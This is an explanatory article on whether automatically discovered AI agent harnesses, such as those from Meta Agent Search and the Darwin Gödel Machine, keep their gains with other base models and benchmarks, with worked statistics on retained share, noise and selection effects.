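# Do automatically discovered AI agent designs transfer to other models and tasks?

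## What is a self-discovered agent design, and what counts as transfer?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a software bug or finding an answer in a large collection of documents. The language model is called the base model. The program around it, called the harness, consists of the model's instructions (prompts), the tools and memory it can use, and the code that determines what happens next. Engineers have mostly written harnesses by hand, but in recent years researchers have also had language models write and rewrite them, keeping the versions that score best on a set of test tasks. An agent design is "self-discovered" when its details come from such a search rather than from an engineer.

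The search doesn't change the base model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, so in principle anyone can attach the discovered harness to another model or use it for other tasks. But the improvement may not transfer. This matters in practice because a search is expensive, as every candidate has to run on many tasks. AI companies also release new models every few months, so a design that helps only one model soon stops being useful.

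### The base model and its harness

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a website that lets people log in with an empty password. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The harness has two tools, a shell for running commands and a file editor. It sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, some general instructions and a description of both tools. The model replies with a request to run a command, such as a search for the word "password" in the code. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The next reply might contain an edit to three lines of a file, and the one after that a request to run the site's tests. The loop continues until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool request.

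*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Every command output lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Codex also comes with different instructions for different models, so its engineers already adjust this widely used, hand-made harness to the base model.

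*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, an older word for the harness. It divides the harness into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. These are all text or code, so a search can edit any of them. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them, measures the model and harness together, so a report that a harness "scores 75%" is incomplete unless it names the model.

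### How a search finds a design

A search starts from a seed harness, usually a simple one. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested how well various models can improve harnesses. Their seed for OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about enterprise documents, is an agent of about 130 lines with three tools, a limit of 24 turns and a generic prompt. From there a typical search repeats a cycle:

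1. A language model reads the current harness, often together with records of earlier attempts, and writes a changed version.
2. The changed harness runs on a set of benchmark tasks, with a base model doing the work.
3. A grader scores each attempt, for example by running software tests or comparing answers.
4. The search puts the new version and its score into an archive.
5. The language model picks something in the archive to build on, and the cycle starts again.

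When the budget runs out, the search returns a final version, usually the one with the best score. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes any such method by its search space (which designs it can express), its search algorithm (how it explores them) and its evaluation function (how it scores them). The paper's method, Meta Agent Search, writes agents in code, as does the later Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent modifies itself.

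The changes this process produces vary in how widely they could help. Ursekar and colleagues list the successive versions from one OfficeQA search. An early change made the agent attempt each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. Another recovered tool requests that the model had written in its text, where the harness would have missed them. A third added a cheat sheet about tables in the documents, and the last few raised the number of parallel attempts to four, five and six. The cheat sheet is unlikely to help with any other collection of documents, and recovering tool requests helps only models that misplace them. Merging several attempts could help many models on many tasks, at a higher cost. The final score combines the effects of all these changes, and a transfer test is one way to separate them.

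A language model can play three roles. The optimizer model writes the changes. The search model runs the candidate harnesses while the search scores them. A new model runs the finished harness but ran none of the candidates during the search. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the optimizer model and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the search model in their study of logic puzzles. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was both the optimizer model and the search model, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the new model. An optimizer model that did not run the candidates counts as a new model if it later runs the harness, because its performance did not affect which candidate won. Replacing the optimizer model does not test transfer, because it produces a different search.

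### What has to change

Testing a harness on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, with the same model, is good practice but does not count as transfer. Researchers need this test because a search picks the version with the highest score, and a high score is partly luck. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, 115 of the 162 searches with a validation score ended with a harness that scored lower on the hidden test tasks than the search's best validation score. Ursekar and colleagues could not tell whether the search had fitted itself to the validation tasks or the test tasks were harder. Either way, the score used to select a harness overstates what the search achieved.

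Transfer means using an agent design in a setting that differs in more than the individual tasks. In the simplest case, the base model changes and the benchmark stays the same. The programming language may also change, so that an agent developed on Python projects has to work in Rust or Java, with different build commands and error messages. Moving to another benchmark keeps the kind of work the same but changes the source, format and grading of the tasks. Moving to another domain changes the work itself, for instance from writing code to answering questions about documents.

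These categories can overlap. For example, testing in a new programming language usually requires a new benchmark. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, optimised one text-classification harness on datasets of medical symptoms, criminal charges and chemical reactions, then reused it on financial terms, emotions and bank customers' queries. They call the latter three new domains, but these could equally be called new benchmarks of the same kind, since the task is still to label text correctly.

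What a transfer test measures also depends on whether the new model works on tasks that the search had already used, and on whether the harness stays frozen. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports results for the two kinds of task separately. A harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8.0 percentage points on the tasks from the search and by 3.4 points on the others. The 3.4-point gain is the better measure of transfer, because changes that suit particular tasks can inflate the 8.0-point gain. *VERSE* (2026) first tests each harness unchanged with a new model and then allows two further rounds of adaptation. Only the frozen test measures transfer in the sense used here, because adaptation is a new search that starts from the transferred harness. The harness of Kim and colleagues filled its memory with labelled examples from each new dataset, but its code stayed the same and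 the seed harness received labelled examples too, so the comparison remains fair.

### Measuring the gain

S(H, M, B) is the success rate of harness H with base model M on benchmark B. H₀ is the seed harness, and H* is the discovered one. The search uses model M and benchmark B, and the transfer test uses M′ and B′. A clean test changes only the model or only the benchmark.

- home gain = S(H*, M, B) − S(H₀, M, B)
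- transferred gain = S(H*, M′, B′) − S(H₀, M′, B′)
- retained share = transferred gain ÷ home gain
- normalised gain = [S(H*) − S(H₀)] ÷ [1 − S(H₀)], with the same model and benchmark throughout

The seed harness appears in the first two lines, and researchers have to rerun it under the new conditions. Otherwise, they could credit the discovered harness with gains that came from a stronger new model. Ursekar and colleagues compare tasks using normalised gain, which is the improvement over the seed divided by the largest improvement possible. A rise from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so the normalised gain is 0.5.

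Retained share is the most natural summary of a transfer test, but it can mislead badly because dividing by a small home gain makes it unstable. The search in *MemoHarness* (2026) produced a harness that raised the score of its home model, GPT-5.3-Codex, by 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same harness raised GLM-5 by 23.3 points and GPT-4.1 by 3.8, so the retained shares are 277% and 45%. The held-out set has 18 tasks, so the home gain used to calculate both percentages amounts to about one and a half tasks.

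A benchmark's ceiling also distorts the retained share. In *StarHarness* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score from 40.0% to 75.0% on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. With the same harness, the stronger GPT-5.5 rose from 50.8% to 78.7%. The retained share is 80%, but GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. When each gain is divided by the model's remaining room for improvement, the results are almost equal, at 58% for GPT-5.4 and 57% for GPT-5.5. This normalisation counts every unsolved task as solvable, though Anthropic warns that a task which frontier models never solve in many attempts is most often broken.

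A very weak seed can also make a design appear to transfer well. For GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for general assistants, Ursekar and colleagues deliberately chose a broken seed that scores zero with every model, so any working harness shows a gain with every model. Almost all the designs that Claude and Kimi models wrote for GAIA gained more with the new models than with the search model, but a retained share above 100% here mostly reflects the difference between a working program and a broken one. Normalising the gains does not remove this problem. The average normalised gain on GAIA was 0.31 when the searches started from the broken seed, 0.16 when they started from a hand-made agent that scored 0.475, and 0.02 when they started from a stronger one that scored 0.596.

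Success rates also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate pass@k, Kim and colleagues run each task n times, count the successes c, and average the following quantity over all tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random all fail. If an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 20%. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 56 contain no success, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

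The two measures can give different results for the same harness. On LawBench, the dataset of criminal charges, Kim and colleagues' optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25.1 points at pass@1 but only 3.0 points at pass@64, so most of the gain came from more reliably solving tasks the model could already solve within 64 attempts. pass@1 also counts one complete run of the harness as one attempt, even if the harness makes six attempts internally and merges them, so a higher pass@1 may partly reflect more computation.

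### Better than what?

Transferred gain compares a harness with the seed on the new model or task. This is the easiest of the three comparisons available there, and it shows only whether the discovered design is better than a deliberately simple one.

The second comparison is with the best hand-made harness, which a user could install instead. A design can improve a lot on its seed and still score below that harness, even before any transfer. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the seed scored 0.241 on Terminal-Bench, and designs from the most successful optimizer set-up averaged about 0.45. OpenCode, an open-source agent that nobody had tuned for the test, scored 0.607 with the same base model.

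The third comparison is with a purpose-built harness, found by searching directly with the new model or on the new task. It shows how much performance is lost by transferring a design instead of searching again. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points on SEC-bench, a benchmark of software security tasks, while a harness built for Gemma-4-31B itself raised it by 32.2 points. A build needs only a few hundred training episodes, so a new search may well be the better choice. *MoHA* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about long videos, presents this comparison as a grid, with a row for each model and columns for the starting harness and the harness adapted to each model. The paper points out that without this comparison, separate searches could have found equally good general designs without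 anyone being able to tell.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a search raises the search model's score from 30% to 50%, a home gain of 20 points. Researchers then run four harnesses with a new model on 200 unseen tasks.

| Harness, run with the new model (invented numbers) | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed harness | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Transferred harness | 96 of 200 | 48% |
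| Best hand-made harness | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Purpose-built harness | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The transferred gain is 8 points and the retained share is 40%. The design passes the first test but fails the second by 7 points and the third by 12, so a user of the new model would have no reason to adopt it. A paper that gave only the top two rows could still correctly report that the design transfers.

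### How large a difference is real?

The same agent can score differently on the same benchmark from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported faults in Python projects. Pass@1 for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They conclude that an improvement of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Many transferred gains are no larger than that.

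The choice of tasks adds a second source of error, since another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the seed and the transferred harness in the invented example, the standard error is 4.9 points. The interval around the 8-point gain runs from −1.7 to +17.7, so the harness may have done nothing.

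This formula treats the two scores as if they came from different tasks. Both harnesses ran on the same 200, and comparing them task by task removes much of the noise from easy and hard tasks. Suppose that 28 tasks were solved only with the transferred harness and 12 only with the seed. If b and c are these two numbers as shares of all tasks, and d = b − c is the gain, then

SE = √[ (b + c − d²)/n ]

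With b = 0.14, c = 0.06 and d = 0.08, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval is 1.9 to 14.1 points. The gain now looks real, though its size is still very uncertain.

Papers rarely report results for each task. When they don't, readers can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which is based on comparisons of many pairs of models. With one attempt per task, the error is about √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the success rate of either system and n is the number of tasks. In the example, this gives 3.5 points, close to the exact figure. For *MemoHarness*, with 18 tasks and a starting score of 72%, it gives 10.6 points for a single attempt per task, more than the whole home gain of 8.4 points.

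Running each task more than once reduces the standard error, but only up to a limit. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of tasks remains. Related tasks increase the standard error. If many tasks come from the same software project, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. In one reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

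Error in either gain makes the retained share uncertain. In the invented example, if the home gain also has a standard error of 3.1 points and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval around the 40% share is roughly 7% to 73%.

All of these intervals describe one finished harness. The search that produced it was also random, and a second search from the same seed harness would have produced a different result. Ursekar and colleagues therefore ran every search three times. When the model gpt-5.6-terra, working inside Codex, optimised the OfficeQA harness, the average normalised gain across the three searches was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.15. Two of that model's nine OfficeQA searches left the seed harness unchanged. Running one harness on more tasks cannot measure this variation, so a claim that a search method yields transferable designs needs evidence from several searches.

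## What did the first transfer tests of searched agents find?

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu and colleagues had one language model design agents for another, then tested whether the best designs worked with other models and on other benchmarks. The agents are simple by current standards. Each answers a single question by calling a model several times, without a coding agent's long loop of commands and outputs. The paper claims that the designs transfer, and for every transfer test it reports the scores of three discovered agents and five to seven hand-made ones.

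### How Meta Agent Search works

The method, Meta Agent Search, gives the optimizer model a Python framework of fewer than 100 lines that can send prompts to a model and pass the replies along. The optimizer model adds one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. That function can call the search model any number of times, with any prompts, and combine the replies in any way Python allows.

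The search starts from an archive of hand-made agents instead of a single seed harness. The simplest, chain of thought, prompts the model to reason before it answers. Self-consistency samples five such answers and combines them. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times. In LLM Debate, several copies of the model argue in different roles for two rounds.

The search then follows the usual cycle, with a few additions. In each round the optimizer model reads the whole archive and is prompted to design an "interestingly new" agent. It reviews its code twice for novelty and mistakes, and can try up to five times to repair an agent that crashes. Every working agent joins the archive, whatever its score. A search lasted 25 or 30 rounds and cost $300 to $500, mostly for running the candidates with GPT-3.5. The optimizer model was GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4.

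### What the discovered agents do

The tests on other models used ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues had agents write the rule as a Python program. An agent could run its program on the example pairs before answering.

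The agent with the highest score on GPT-3.5, the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, works as follows:

1. It asks for five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example.
2. It collects "human-like" feedback on each program, plus reviews from an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert. All four reviewers are GPT-3.5 with different prompts.
3. It revises each program three times, running every revision on the examples.
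4. It passes the three programs that solve the most examples to a final call, which writes the program that produces the answer.

The discovered agent can make 41 model calls on one puzzle, while self-consistency takes five samples and Self-Refine makes at most 11 calls. Some of the discovered agent's advantage may come from this extra computation, and the paper does not compare the methods at equal compute.

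The tests on other tasks used agents found on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages. The best of these, the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, sends a question to copies of the model playing different roles and combines their answers. Another prompts the model for a "visual representation" of the problem, checks it with a second call, and then uses it to solve the problem. GPT-3.5 handles only text, so the representation is a description in words.

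### The same puzzles with other models

Hu and colleagues took the three best ARC agents and ran them unchanged with Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent attempted 60 puzzles, with grids no larger than 5 × 5, five times each. The table gives success rates in percent with the paper's 95% confidence intervals. The three hand-made agents shown include the best-scoring one for each model.

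| Agent | GPT-3.5 (search model) | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.0 ± 2.5 | 30.0 ± 5.2 | 38.7 ± 5.5 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 ± 3.8 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 32.3 ± 8.9 | 39.7 ± 5.5 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 ± 3.9 | 9.7 ± 3.3 | 37.0 ± 5.3 | 48.3 ± 5.7 |
| Chain of thought (hand-made) | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 4.3 ± 2.2 | 17.7 ± 4.4 | 25.3 ± 5.0 |
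| Self-consistency (hand-made) | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 5.3 ± 2.5 | 19.7 ± 4.5 | 26.3 ± 4.9 |
| Self-Refine (hand-made) | 6.7 ± 2.7 | 6.3 ± 2.8 | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 39.3 ± 5.5 |

On GPT-4o, all three discovered agents beat the best hand-made agent, by 7 to 14 points. On Sonnet, only the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent does so by a meaningful margin, and the other two score about the same as Self-Refine. Scores on Haiku are too low to distinguish most of the agents. GPT-4o counts as a new model, but it also wrote the agents. That may be why all three do well on it, though results from one model are not enough to tell.

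The ranking of the three agents also reversed. The agent that came third with GPT-3.5 came first with every new model, and the original leader came last. With GPT-3.5, these two agents had been only one percentage point apart, a difference of three successes in 300 attempts. With Sonnet, they were almost ten points apart, and the original leader did no better than Self-Refine.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging and improving its own answers, so it needs an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. The results for hand-made agents give this some support, because refinement seems to help stronger models more. Self-Refine beats chain of thought by 0.7 points on GPT-3.5, 5.3 on GPT-4o and 14.0 on Sonnet.

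The claim that GPT-3.5 benefited from elaborate feedback is weaker. A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that ARC answers are scored only on whether the output grid is correct, so it is unclear why experts on efficiency and readability would help. The paper does not include the ablation that the review recommends, an experiment that removes the experts one at a time. To avoid repetition, the published code also splits the combined feedback into single words and puts them in a Python set, which drops duplicates and loses the word order. The call that revises the program therefore receives the feedback as a jumble of words. Repeated attempts, checked against the examples, could explain much of this agent's score without any useful feedback.

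### How reliable are the ARC scores?

Hu and colleagues chose the three agents by their accuracy on the 60 test puzzles, instead of choosing them on validation puzzles and then testing once. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that Hu's team confirmed to them that it had run every candidate on the test set and taken the best. This confirmation appears in a discussion of ARC, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the other benchmarks.

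Selection of this kind inflates the home score. If 25 agents all had a true success rate of 10%, the top scorer would be expected to reach about 13% over 300 independent attempts each. The discovered agents scored 12.7 to 13.7% at home, so their real advantage over self-consistency's 8.0% could be much smaller than it looks. This problem affects the transferred scores less, because each new model made fresh attempts, but those scores still come from the same 60 puzzles, which may happen to suit the chosen agents.

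The intervals are also too narrow. Their widths match those expected from 300 separate puzzles, but five attempts at one puzzle give less information than one attempt at each of five puzzles. If the puzzles' difficulty varied as evenly as in Miller's worked example, the interval around 48.3% would be about ±8.6 points instead of ±5.7. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it isn't possible because the paper doesn't report results for individual puzzles.

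Even if the 300 attempts were independent, the Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent's lead over the best hand-made agent would have a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 21 points on GPT-4o and 1 to 17 on Sonnet. The smallest of the three leads on GPT-4o, 7.0 points, would have an interval of about 0 to 14. The evidence that one agent transferred is good for GPT-4o and fairly good for Sonnet, but the evidence for the other two agents is weak. Hu and colleagues did not run a search with Claude or GPT-4o as the search model, so the transferred agents cannot be compared with agents built for those models.

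### Other tasks with the same model

In the second set of tests, Hu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the model and changed the tasks. They ran the three best MGSM agents on four other maths benchmarks and three outside maths, which were DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). DROP answers are scored out of 100 by how closely they match the reference, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

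| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Three agents from MGSM | Purpose-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (search benchmark) | 39.0 | 47.4 to 53.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 | none |
| GSM-Hard (maths) | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 | none |
| SVAMP (maths) | 78.5 | 80.6 to 82.6 | none |
| ASDiv (maths) | 89.2 | 89.8 to 91.8 | none |
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 | 69.6 |
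| GPQA (science) | 31.6 | 28.6 to 29.9 | 34.6 |

The largest gain is on GSM8K, where the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture beats the best hand-made agent by 25.9 points, compared with 14.4 on MGSM, the benchmark used in the search. But MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The tests on GSM8K and GSM-Hard therefore show a modest form of transfer, in which the agents don't depend on the exact wording or language of a problem.

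SVAMP and ASDiv are better evidence of transfer within maths, and there the gains shrink to a few points, partly because GPT-3.5 already does well on them. The Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture makes 24% fewer errors than the best hand-made agent on ASDiv, the same reduction as on MGSM, and 14% fewer on SVAMP. The confidence intervals overlap on both SVAMP and ASDiv.

On DROP the maths agents beat every hand-made agent by at least 4.6 points, with intervals of about one point. This is the paper's strongest result for transfer to a different kind of task. Searching again on DROP still produces a better agent, which beats the best hand-made one by 13.6 points. The transferred agents achieve between 34% and 45% of that lead.

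On MMLU, one maths agent scores 1.1 points higher than the best hand-made agent and the other two score lower. On GPQA all three score lower, though by less than the margin of error. Even agents built for these two benchmarks gain only three or four points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions, which rearranging calls to the model cannot supply. The review on emptysqua.re makes the same point with an MMLU question about the W-shaped constellation in the northern sky. Without web access, an agent can answer it only if the model has already learned that the constellation is Cassiopeia.

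The paper says of both sets of tests that the discovered agents "consistently outperform the baselines". Across the three new models and seven new benchmarks, they beat the best hand-made agent in 23 of 30 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error. The appendix more carefully describes the science result as matching the hand-made agents. Comparing against the best of several hand-made agents, chosen after seeing the scores, is a demanding standard, but a user who can try all of them would apply the same one.

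### Later re-runs of the search

If the gains in the original setting were partly luck, there was less real improvement to transfer. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) repeated the search three times on each of four benchmarks, again with GPT-4o as the optimizer model and GPT-3.5 as the search model. Agents were chosen by their scores on training questions and then tested on separate ones.

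| Benchmark | Gain over the best hand-made agent, Hu and colleagues | Same gain, El and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| DROP | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| GPQA | 3.0 | −0.3 |

El and colleagues also tested the role of the archive. In one variant, the optimizer model saw only the original hand-made agents, not its own earlier designs. Its agents averaged 55.9 across the four benchmarks, against 52.2 with the full archive, and scored 51.8 against 41.2 on MGSM. The optimizer model therefore did better without the accumulated designs in these experiments, though Hu and colleagues may be right that the best ARC agent in their search combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

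Results also differ greatly between searches. When Hu and colleagues started a search on MGSM with an empty archive, the best agent scored 67.5%, compared with 53.4% for a search that began with hand-made agents. They suggest that the lack of examples encouraged more varied designs, but with only one search of each kind, chance explains the difference equally well. The transfer tests used agents from the weaker search, so another run might have produced quite different transfer results.

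Jwalapuram and colleagues ran new searches with later models, using the same model as both optimizer and search model, so the agents were built for the model that ran them. They compared these agents with self-consistency using five samples. With GPT-4o, the searched agents scored lower on all five benchmarks. With GPT-5, they were 0.7 points ahead on a set of very hard maths problems, at about seven times the cost, and behind on the other four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults, they solved 27.2% of the tasks, compared with 57.1% for self-consistency. The comparison somewhat favours self-consistency, because the researchers shortened most of the GPT-5 searches to save money and reported the best score they observed for self-consistency. Even so, gaps this large suggest that a design should beat repeated sampling before its transfer is worth measuring.

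A searched agent can perform worse than the one it started from. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) applied the same search method to existing navigation agents and tested the resulting agents on new episodes. One agent, MapGPT, improved from 39.4% to 44.4%, but another, SmartWay, fell from 27.7% to 18.7%. Two more searches for SmartWay found mostly the same edits, so the harmful design was probably not due to chance in one search.

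Other research now uses the original agents as baselines. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) represents Meta Agent Search on maths problems by running the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture from the 2024 paper with two small models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. This baseline is also a transfer test, so a poor score could be due to the search method or the move from GPT-3.5 to Qwen3.

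## Did the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carry over to other models and benchmarks?

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a search similar to Meta Agent Search to coding agents. They ran one search on SWE-bench Verified and another on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. They then tested the best agent from each search with other models and on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent raised the score in all of these tests. The Polyglot agent greatly helped the model used in its search but barely helped other models.

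### How the agent rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

The seed harness is a simple loop with two tools, a shell and a file editor. The editor can display, create or overwrite a whole file, but it cannot display or change part of one. A model can do both through the shell, and the shell's description suggests a command for viewing a range of lines.

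Each search ran for 80 iterations, and each iteration produced one new agent. On SWE-bench an iteration works as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement to the harness.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to its own code.
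4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these and ranks among the two best agents so far, it attempts another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes in both searches. The candidate agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench search and on OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini in the Polyglot search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore a new model for the Polyglot agent but not for the SWE-bench agent. One SWE-bench search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which is a strong practical reason to reuse the result.

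The searches improved the tools and the workflow. The editor could now show selected lines and replace one piece of text with another. Workflow changes included making several attempts at a task, using information from earlier attempts, and having a model judge which solution was best.

### The same benchmark with another model

The table gives success rates in percent. The SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks and the Polyglot scores from the full benchmark of about 225 tasks. The 95% intervals are estimates from the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, where p is the average of the two scores.

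| Search benchmark | Base model | Seed harness | Discovered harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (search model) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 ± 7 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 ± 7 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 ± 6 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (search model) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 ± 5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 ± 6 |
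| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 ± 6 |

The SWE-bench agent clearly improved results with both new models, with retained shares of 135% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% for o3-mini. The Polyglot agent's retained shares are only 8% and 7%. Each of its gains with a Claude model is about three tasks, and the true gain could easily be zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements "generalize across FMs, rather than being tightly coupled to the specific FM" (an FM, or foundation model, is the base model here). The SWE-bench results in the main text support this, but the Polyglot results with Claude models, which are in an appendix, do not. The gain was 16.5 points with o3-mini and 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference far too large to be sampling noise.

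A ceiling effect does not obviously explain the Polyglot result either, because the two Claude models failed about two-thirds of the tasks with the seed harness. The normalised gain was 0.19 for o3-mini and 0.02 for each Claude model.

Another possible explanation is that the Polyglot search mostly fixed difficulties that o3-mini had with the seed harness and the Claude models did not. On Polyglot, o3-mini started far behind the Claude models, and even with the discovered harness it scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the seed harness. On SWE-bench, all three models started at about 20%, so the search may have fixed a problem they shared.

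The whole-file editor is a likely candidate. SWE-bench tasks often call for a small change in a large project, sometimes across several files. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, so overwriting the file is reasonable.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because many of the tasks are related. Of the 200 SWE-bench tasks on the published list, 153 come from the web framework Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. Polyglot repeats exercises across languages. For example, the exercise "wordy" appears in Rust, Java, JavaScript and Python among the 60 tasks that the search used.

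Selection also affects the home gains. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the search used for scoring, the best agent reached 38.0%, up from 14.0% for the seed. On the full benchmark it reached 30.7%, so the home gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5. The SWE-bench agent was not tested on a larger set in this way. If its home gain is also overstated, its true retained shares are higher than 135% and 33%.

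### Changing the benchmark as well

Zhang and colleagues also took the agent found with each benchmark and tested it on the other. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed agent. The agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the seed.

The seed agent's scores show that each evolved agent switched to the other search's model as well as its benchmark. The 14.2% baseline on Polyglot is the seed's score with o3-mini, whereas it scores 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the SWE-bench agent, evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, must have run on o3-mini in the Polyglot test. The 20.0% baseline on SWE-bench is the seed's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas it scores 23.0% with o3-mini, so the Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, must have run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench test.

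The next table sets out the gains over the seed, in percentage points, for every combination of these two models and benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 30.0 (home) | 10.0 | not reported | 14.7 |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 4.5 | not reported | 1.3 | 16.5 (home) |

This arrangement lets us compare each transferred agent with one built for the target benchmark. On Polyglot with o3-mini, the SWE-bench agent gained 14.7 points, or 89% of the purpose-built agent's 16.5-point gain. The two agents' scores differ by 1.8 points, or about four tasks. On SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent gained 4.5 points, or 15% of the purpose-built agent's 30.0-point gain.

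Dividing by the home gain would give retained shares of 49% and 27%. When the benchmark changes, it makes more sense to divide by the purpose-built agent's gain, because a point is not equally hard to earn on Polyglot and SWE-bench.

The 14.7-point gain has an uncertainty interval of about 9 to 20 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the 4.5-point gain is about −1 to 10 points, which includes zero, so the Polyglot agent may not have improved performance on SWE-bench at all.

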